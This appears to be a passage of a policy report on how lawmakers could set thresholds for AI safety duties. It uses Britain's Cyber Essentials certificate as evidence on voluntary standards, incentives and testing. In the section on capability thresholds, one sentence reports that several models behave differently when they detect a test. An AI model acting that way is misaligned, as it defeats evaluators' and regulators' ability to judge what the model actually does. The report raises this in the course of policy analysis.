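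### Thresholds based on capability, users or use

Lawmakers could assign duties based on what a model can do, how many people use it, or what they use it for. The table applies each approach to cases from earlier sections.

| | Compute and revenue | Capability | Number of users | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full duties | Covered | Covered | Depends on the product |
| Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 | Light duties or none | Covered if the test includes hacking | Unknown, because copies are untracked | Probably not covered |
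| Arc Institute, with Evo 2 | No duties | Depends on a biological test that doesn't exist yet | Unknown, because copies are untracked | Covered only if the law lists biological design |
| FoloToy | No duties | Not covered | Probably too few | Covered if the law lists children's toys |
| Start-up that sells a hiring tool | No duties | Not covered | Probably too few | Covered |

A capability threshold fits the danger best, since GLM-5.3 would count as a hacking risk however much Z.ai earns. But a developer may not know whether its model has crossed the threshold until it has paid for training. Someone also has to choose the tests and keep them up to date, and several models already behave differently when they detect a test. A developer could also avoid the duties by testing badly.

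The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with an audience, such as a chatbot giving teenagers bad advice, but a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which a single user can cause.

Rules based on how AI is used, like Colorado's, apply to small firms and protect people from ordinary harms such as being unfairly turned down for an apartment. They do little to stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded general-purpose model, because the criminal won't declare the use.

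Compute and revenue are appealing measures because each is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these same qualities, and whether outsiders can verify the result, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Lawmakers could also combine the approaches. Any developer whose model came close to the leaders on public benchmarks would have to run a short set of standard tests for dangerous capabilities, and only those whose models failed would need a full safety programme. A government institute could run the tests for developers that can't afford them. This would cover companies like Z.ai, at least formally, and exempt the maker of an invoice sorter. It would also require a regulator with technical staff, and Colorado has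 just budgeted for less than half of one staff position.

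## Voluntary standards and certificates: take-up and effects

Firms that no AI law covers can still follow a voluntary standard or earn a certificate. Governments and standards bodies have written several for AI, but mostly since 2022, so there has been little time to see results. Cyber Essentials, Britain's certificate for basic computer security, has run since 2014. Its records show how many small firms join a voluntary scheme and why, and give some idea of whether joining makes them safer.

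### How Cyber Essentials works

In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W traces the scheme to a government investigation of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped.

*Cyber Essentials*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that owns the scheme, describes five controls. Firewalls filter traffic between a firm's network and the internet. Secure configuration means changing risky settings, such as a factory password. User access control limits each account to what its owner needs. Malware protection blocks viruses, and security update management means installing fixes for known flaws.

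To get the certificate, the plumbing supplier with 30 staff would fill in an online questionnaire about these controls, have its board sign the answers and pay a certification body to check them. The certificate lasts a year. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, covers the same controls, but an outside assessor tests the firm's systems.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the basic fee as £320 to £600 plus tax, depending on the firm's size; the supplier would pay £440. Forensic Control (2026), which sells certification, charges firms of that size £2,250 for both levels together. Neither price includes fixing any problems that the questionnaire or the assessor finds.

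Certified firms can also get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost. According to *Access to incident response included with Cyber Essentials* (2025), from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, a firm must be based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have a turnover under £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in when it applies. The policy includes a 24-hour helpline, which may be more useful than the money to a firm with no computer specialist.

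Since 2014 the UK government has required a Cyber Essentials certificate, or proof of equivalent controls, for certain public contracts. *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), its note for public buyers, gives examples such as a CV-writing service that holds jobseekers' personal details. It exempts a driving instructor who teaches ten people and hardly uses a computer. Buyers must not require the certificate for every contract, partly because that could deter small firms from bidding.

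### How many firms have the certificate

Britain issued 46,245 basic Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, about 20 percent more than the year before. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the number of certificates with the number of private businesses that have employees. CyberSmart sells certification, but it took both sets of numbers from the government.

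| Staff | Certificates | Share of businesses that size |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| All | 46,245 | 3.3% |

Small firms pay the lowest fees but are the least likely to hold a certificate. The share of firms with 10 to 49 staff that hold one rose from 6.2 to 7.4 percent in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach the present level for large companies in about 11 years, when the scheme would be 23 years old.

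CyberSmart estimates that 85 to 90 percent of firms that join renew, although the rate in the latest quarter was the lowest in the series.

The percentages in the table are approximate, because one organisation can hold several certificates. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, 35 percent of large businesses said they held a certificate. The table's figure is higher, at 52 percent, probably because large organisations often certify different parts separately. Among small businesses, 12 percent said they held a certificate, which is higher than the figure based on the certificate count. Some owners may have been mistaken about what they hold.

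In the same survey, only 17 percent of businesses recognised the scheme's name, but 24 percent reported controls in all five areas. A count of certificates therefore leaves out many firms that have adopted the measures on their own. It also leaves out firms that wrongly believe they have, and there may be many of these, since certified firms told government researchers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

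### Whether certified firms are safer

The most quoted evidence comes from insurance. Anne W, citing the provider of the free policy, reports that organisations with the certificate are 92 percent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) says an earlier figure of 80 percent came from 2022 claims and compared organisations with the same insurance policy.

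But careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make one claim per 100 firms a year and careless firms make five. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful but only 20 percent of the others are, certified firms will make 1.4 claims per 100 firms a year and the others 4.2. Certified firms would then claim two thirds less often even if certification had no effect.

For this kind of selection to explain the whole 92 percent, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, and the certificate would have to separate the two groups almost perfectly. That seems unlikely. But careful firms could be claiming less because of the same five controls, which they might have installed without the certificate. In that case the controls would work well, but the certificate would add little.

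DSIT's evaluation found some support for this. DSIT surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had one. The first group thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certifying. They were also more worried about attacks, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. DSIT says they may have been more inclined towards security from the start, or overconfident about what they would have done.

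The evaluation did not measure whether certification reduced successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. The government can't easily fill that gap. The minister Narayan (2025) told Parliament in December that the government knew which organisations had certified but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year. Simply comparing attack rates between certified and uncertified organisations would mislead, because large businesses are the most likely both to certify and to report breaches. In one year, 69 percent of large businesses reported a breach, compared with 46 percent of small ones.

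The evidence that the controls themselves work is better. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's reports, drawing each attack as a tree of events and marking where a control could have stopped it. The five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. Once attackers were further inside a network, firms often needed other measures as well, such as backups, staff awareness and monitoring. This method shows what the controls could have done if firms had applied them properly, and a certificate does not guarantee that firms do so.

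The best evidence about the effect of certification itself may come from St. James's Place, a wealth management company. According to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, it began requiring its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus in 2023 and has since seen about 80 percent fewer security incidents. The NCSC says the partner network includes more than 2,800 independent businesses. Because certification was compulsory, the drop can't be explained simply by careful firms choosing to get certified.

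A general decline in attacks could explain part of the 80 percent drop, but DSIT's surveys show only a modest fall, from 50 percent of businesses reporting a breach or attack in 2023/24 to 43 percent in 2025/26. St. James's Place also counted the incidents itself and may have introduced other protections at the same time. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that a tested certificate can help when firms can't opt out.

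### AI frameworks and certificates

The five controls work in almost any office because most offices face the same common attacks. AI products fail in more varied ways. An AI teddy bear may talk about sex and a hiring tool may reject good applicants, and no short list of settings would fix both. Under most AI schemes, a firm therefore sets up a process for finding and managing its own risks, which takes more judgement than installing updates.

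That is hard on small firms. In *Right-sizing AI governance*, Catenacci and Cooke argue that most advice on governing AI was developed around the needs of large companies that could hire specialists and outside help. They run a consultancy and have an interest in saying so, but the schemes' contents partly support their claim.

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, dividing risk management into four functions. A firm governs by deciding who is responsible, maps where it uses AI and whom that could harm, measures the risks, and manages them by deciding what to fix first. The plumbing supplier could do a basic version in a few days by listing its one chatbot, testing it on refund questions and naming someone to read the complaints.

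The framework is free, and firms can use as much of it as they like. NIST does not certify users, so customers cannot check a firm's claim to follow the framework against an official register. Measuring take-up means asking firms, and as in other surveys of AI practices, question wording and overclaiming can distort the results.

**ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out a management system for AI. A firm that follows it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. The firm can then pay an outside body to audit and certify the system.

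The older ISO/IEC 27001 standard for information security works in a similar way, so its cost is a rough guide to that of an AI certificate. *How do you become cyber certified*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, puts the cost of ISO/IEC 27001 at about £6,000 for a micro business and up to £30,000 for a large organisation. The lower figure is nearly 19 times what a micro business pays for Cyber Essentials. An AI certificate could cost more or less, but the supplier would be unlikely to spend thousands of pounds on one chatbot unless a customer insisted.

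A firm can pass an ISO/IEC 27001 audit and still lack basic cyber protection. The UK government warns its buyers that certified companies don't automatically meet Cyber Essentials, because their certificates don't usually cover all five of its controls and auditors are unlikely to test them. DSIT's evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that had the ISO certificate but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the controls. A firm could likewise have an excellent procedure for reviewing AI risks but never have tested its chatbot against attacks.

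In November 2024, Britain's technology ministry published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool aimed at small firms and start-ups. It draws on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and its questions cover a firm's internal processes, how it handles risks and how it communicates with users. Answering them takes only time, but nobody outside the firm checks the answers, so they give a customer less assurance than even a basic Cyber Essentials certificate.

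British firms could benefit from a voluntary standard for managing AI risks. In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 percent had security practices for managing its risks, or about 7 percent of all businesses. The question covered only security, and some of the 31 percent were not yet using AI.

**AI Verify**, a Singaporean scheme launched in 2022, combines a checklist of processes with free software that tests AI systems. In 2025 its organisers paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to learn how to test finished products. Outside testing of this kind is closer to Cyber Essentials Plus than to a questionnaire. The trial is weak evidence of how many small firms would pay for such tests, because it involved only 17 organisations, all volunteers. A firm with no technical staff would also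 need help to run the free software.

The Australian government issued a voluntary standard with ten guardrails in September 2024, then reduced its advice to six practices in October 2025. The guidance is free and does not lead to a certificate. The government's monthly survey of small and medium-sized firms can't show how many of them read the guidance, or whether they would have taken the same precautions without it.

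**The G7 blueprint.** Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published *The SME AI adoption blueprint* after a G7 summit in June 2025. Small firms can't sign up to it, because it consists mainly of recommendations to governments. Most of these aim to get more firms to use AI by improving broadband, computing power, training and finance.

The blueprint's governance section recommends simplified compliance lists, privacy guides and toolkits, which governments would write with business associations. The blueprint also suggests a marketplace where small firms could find certified AI tools. That could help the plumbing supplier more than a checklist would, because the software company would do the compliance work once for all its customers. It also proposes offering advice along with loans and grants, so a firm might hear about risks from its bank when it buys an AI tool.

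### Reporting and sharing among developers

One voluntary scheme for developers is the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. It asks organisations a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks and publishes their answers. The OECD analysed responses from 20 organisations, ranging from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to much smaller ones, and found that few checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

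Taking part requires only staff time, so a start-up can publish answers alongside Google's. But organisations that volunteer to describe their safeguards probably have better ones than those that don't. So if few volunteers compare their controls with results, the practice is unlikely to be common among other organisations.

The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Small developers can read its published reports on safety practices, but the information that members share privately about weaknesses and threats doesn't automatically reach a start-up whose model has the same fault. The reports are written for companies with staff to carry out the evaluations, so they are more useful to a growing developer than to a firm that rents a chatbot.

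### What makes firms certify

In a statement of research priorities written with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They call for stronger incentives and accountability to get developers to use those methods. Cyber Essentials gives some evidence on which incentives work, because applicants must state why they are certifying. The table totals CyberSmart's data for the four quarters to June 2026.

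| Reason given | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 18,301 | 39.7% |
| To improve security | 13,765 | 29.8% |
| A commercial contract required it | 5,736 | 12.4% |
| A government contract required it | 5,291 | 11.5% |
| A regulator required it | 1,347 | 2.9% |
| An insurer required it | 894 | 1.9% |
| A grant required it | 185 | 0.4% |
| Other | 628 | 1.4% |

Free tools are the cheapest option for a government. In DSIT's research, 13 percent of organisations that had never certified said they had used the scheme's published guidance to improve their security. Certificate counts would not show this gain. But free material mostly helps people who look for it, and when DSIT asked businesses where they got security advice, only 1 percent named the NCSC. Free guard models have the same limitation, and someone also has to install them.

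**Purchasing requirements** have done more. In the 2024 evaluation, 35 percent of users named government contracts as the main reason they first certified. The share is now lower, at 11.5 percent, partly because the table also covers renewals and partly because other sources of demand have grown faster. Between the year to June 2024 and the year to June 2026, certificates for government contracts rose by 22 percent, while the total number of certificates rose by 40 percent.

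The government is now extending the requirement. The Ministry of Defence's *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026) reports that it has asked all its industry partners to reach the entry level of a defence scheme by 31 December 2026, which includes Cyber Essentials certification for their important systems. A similar rule for AI could reach many suppliers quickly, and FAR.AI has proposed using its Minimal Standard for Safeguards this way. Such a rule would not cover a toy maker or dental practice that never bids for public work.

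Customers' demands may be the strongest influence on take-up. Commercial contracts account for slightly more certificates than government contracts, and many firms that certify to give customers confidence may be responding to an unwritten expectation. One large buyer can also have a big effect. The St. James's Place network has 2,800 businesses, equal to about 6 percent of all the certificates issued in the latest year.

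CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026) describes a Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in April 2026, under which large organisations promise to spread the certificate through their supply chains. They have to require it only where the risk warrants it, so the effect will depend on how they judge their suppliers. CyberSmart is a founding signatory and would gain business if the pledge works.

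Most buyers, however, don't ask their suppliers for certificates. DSIT found that only 15 percent of businesses review the security risks of their immediate suppliers. Among certified organisations, 61 percent said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, but only 15 percent had made certification compulsory for suppliers. In AI, Amazon's requirement for safety approval has already kept some toys off its site, which shows that one large retailer can have an effect without waiting for others to act.

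Insurance terms have had little direct effect. Fewer than 2 percent of applicants certified because an insurer required it. In DSIT's survey, 47 percent of firms had cyber insurance, so a lack of policies doesn't fully explain the weak effect. Suffering a breach or attack may not push firms to improve either. Businesses that had suffered one reported a median cost of £0 for the most disruptive incident, and only the worst 5 percent of cases cost £4,000 or more.

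Insurers could have more influence over AI if they charged careful firms less, but they would need claims data to know which measures reduce losses. Their influence also depends on the amount of cover. A free £25,000 policy for AI errors would pay for €20,000 of mistaken refunds, but only a tiny fraction of the €10 million of harm that a faulty tool for prioritising patients might cause. The small company behind such a tool would still have most of its old incentive to skimp on safety.

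Legal protection is the incentive with the least evidence behind it. Colorado's first AI law protected firms that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but that protection disappeared along with the law. A 2025 Texas law protects some companies that find and fix their own violations while substantially following a recognised framework, but it is too soon to tell whether this protection persuades small firms to do more.

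In theory, the incentive to get certified is strong. Without a safety programme, the company behind the patient tool would expect to lose €20,000 a year to damages claims. If a certificate were a complete defence, the company would save that €20,000 by getting one, even if its product stayed just as dangerous. The people it harmed would have no one to sue. A legislator could limit this risk by protecting only firms whose product also passes a test.

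### Do certificates reward paperwork?

Critics say certificates teach firms to produce documents. The basic Cyber Essentials certificate is open to this objection because a firm assesses itself and the certification body mainly checks its answers. The firm can leave part of its business out of the certificate, and the certificate does not cover the security of a cloud service that holds its customers' data. The UK government warns buyers that the scheme gives no assurance about specific products, and that a firm that stops installing updates may fall below the standard long before its one-year certificate expires.

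Filling in a form can still change what a firm does. In DSIT's evaluation, 76 percent of users said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls, and 71 percent agreed that the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously. These are the opinions of people who paid for the certificate. The interviews that describe firms finding and closing gaps are stronger evidence.

Testing answers the objection most directly, and some small firms pay for it. About 30 percent of the certificates issued to firms with 10 to 49 staff were followed by certification at the Plus level, although the two levels together cost about five times the basic fee. Half of those issued to large organisations were.

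An AI version of Plus would need an assessor to use the product as customers do, in long conversations and with awkward requests. For the online pharmacy, that might mean asking the chatbot several hundred questions about medicines, including some it should refuse. Retraining the chatbot could make the result out of date within weeks, so the pharmacy would also need a shorter retest after each major change. The price of those retests may matter more to a small firm than the price of the certificate.
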